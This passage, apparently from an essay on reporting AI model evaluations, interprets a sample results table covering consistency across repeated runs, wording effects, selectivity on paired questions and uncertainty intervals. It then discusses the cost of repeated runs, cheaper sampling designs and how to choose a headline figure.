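| Wording | 86, 88, 88 and 90% for the four wordings |
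| Difficulty | 95% right on the least demanding third of questions, 90% on the middle third, 79% on the most demanding |
| Pairs | Selectivity 0.76: 93% right when the hidden constraint applies, 83% when it does not |
| Help | With an added instruction to state the goal first, 94% right and selectivity 0.88 |
| Comparison | 1.5 points better than the previous version on the same questions (interval −0.2 to +3.2) |
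| Marking | 120 unreadable answers counted as wrong; people re-marked 300 answers and disagreed on four |

The purpose comes first because the other details depend on it. These customers will type only a question into the finished product, so the evaluator used the product's system prompt and default settings. The version date matters because companies update models without renaming them.

The questions are unpublished so that the model can't have learned the answers. The people who answered them had no part in selecting them, which avoids the problem that inflated the human baseline in CORE-100. The evaluator treated the 300 pairs as the independent units when computing the interval around the average. Treating the 12,000 answers as independent would have given a margin of about 0.6 points instead of 2.

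The line on repetition shows that more than a third of the questions produced at least one wrong answer, although an average of 88 percent might suggest that only one in eight gives trouble. The model got 384 questions right every time, 12 wrong every time, and 204 right only some of the time. The 12 it always got wrong are the best place to look for something the model can't do, and the evaluator should retest them with help.

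The four wordings have similar overall scores, but wording could still affect results on individual questions. Because each wording has five runs, the evaluator can check whether results on those 204 questions change more often between wordings than between runs of the same wording. This would be impossible with one run of each wording, as in Brittlebench.

Of the model's answers to the least demanding questions, 5 percent were wrong. This error rate matters most if customers mostly ask simple questions, since they are unlikely to check the answers. On the paired questions, the model scored 10 percentage points lower when the constraint was absent than when it was present, which shows that it applies constraints too often. If the company had tested only questions with a constraint, it would have reported 93 percent accuracy.

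The added instruction raised both accuracy and selectivity, so it made the model better at telling the two situations apart, and the average of 88 percent understates what the model can do. The company could add the instruction to its product after checking that it still works in the full system prompt. The model probably improved on the previous version, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the company shouldn't advertise an improvement.

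The last line lets readers judge how much the marking of unreadable answers affects the average. Leaving those answers out would raise it from 88 to 88.9 percent. If a tenth of the answers had been unreadable, the average would have mostly measured formatting.

### Cost, and readers who want one number

The specimen needs 20 times as many answers as a benchmark that asks each question once. This is affordable for short questions but may not be for long tasks. Twenty runs of ARC-AGI-3 would cost several hundred thousand dollars at the prices ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

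The company could get most of this information with 2,500 answers instead of 12,000. It would ask all 600 questions once, rotating the four wordings among them, and collect the full 20 answers for only 100 questions. The margin of error on the average would grow from 2 points to about 3. The share of questions the model gets right every time would be much less certain, at 64 percent plus or minus 9, but still precise enough to show that the model is inconsistent. Rotating the wordings requires no extra answers and keeps the average from depending on one arbitrary choice of wording.

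For an expensive agent benchmark, even two runs of each task give a rough estimate of how often the result changes, although they can't show which tasks are unstable. An evaluator who can afford only one run should say so and avoid claims about reliability.

The other objection, a reasonable one, is that customers, journalists and officials want a single number and will ignore a table. Combining everything into an index doesn't solve this. Rabanser and colleagues propose a score in which better-calibrated confidence can offset worse robustness, which would mislead a buyer who cares about only one of them. They advise readers to look at the individual measures that matter for their use.

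The headline result should depend on what the evaluation is for. For a product that acts without supervision, it would be the 64 percent of questions the model gets right every time. If a person checks each answer, the average of 88 percent is more relevant. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the headline would be the best result the evaluators could obtain with help.

Reporting more numbers also gives a company more to choose from, and it may advertise only the 98 percent. Evaluators can limit this by specifying the headline measure, the number of wordings and the number of runs before they run the test, as Li and colleagues did when they preregistered their analysis of CORE-100.
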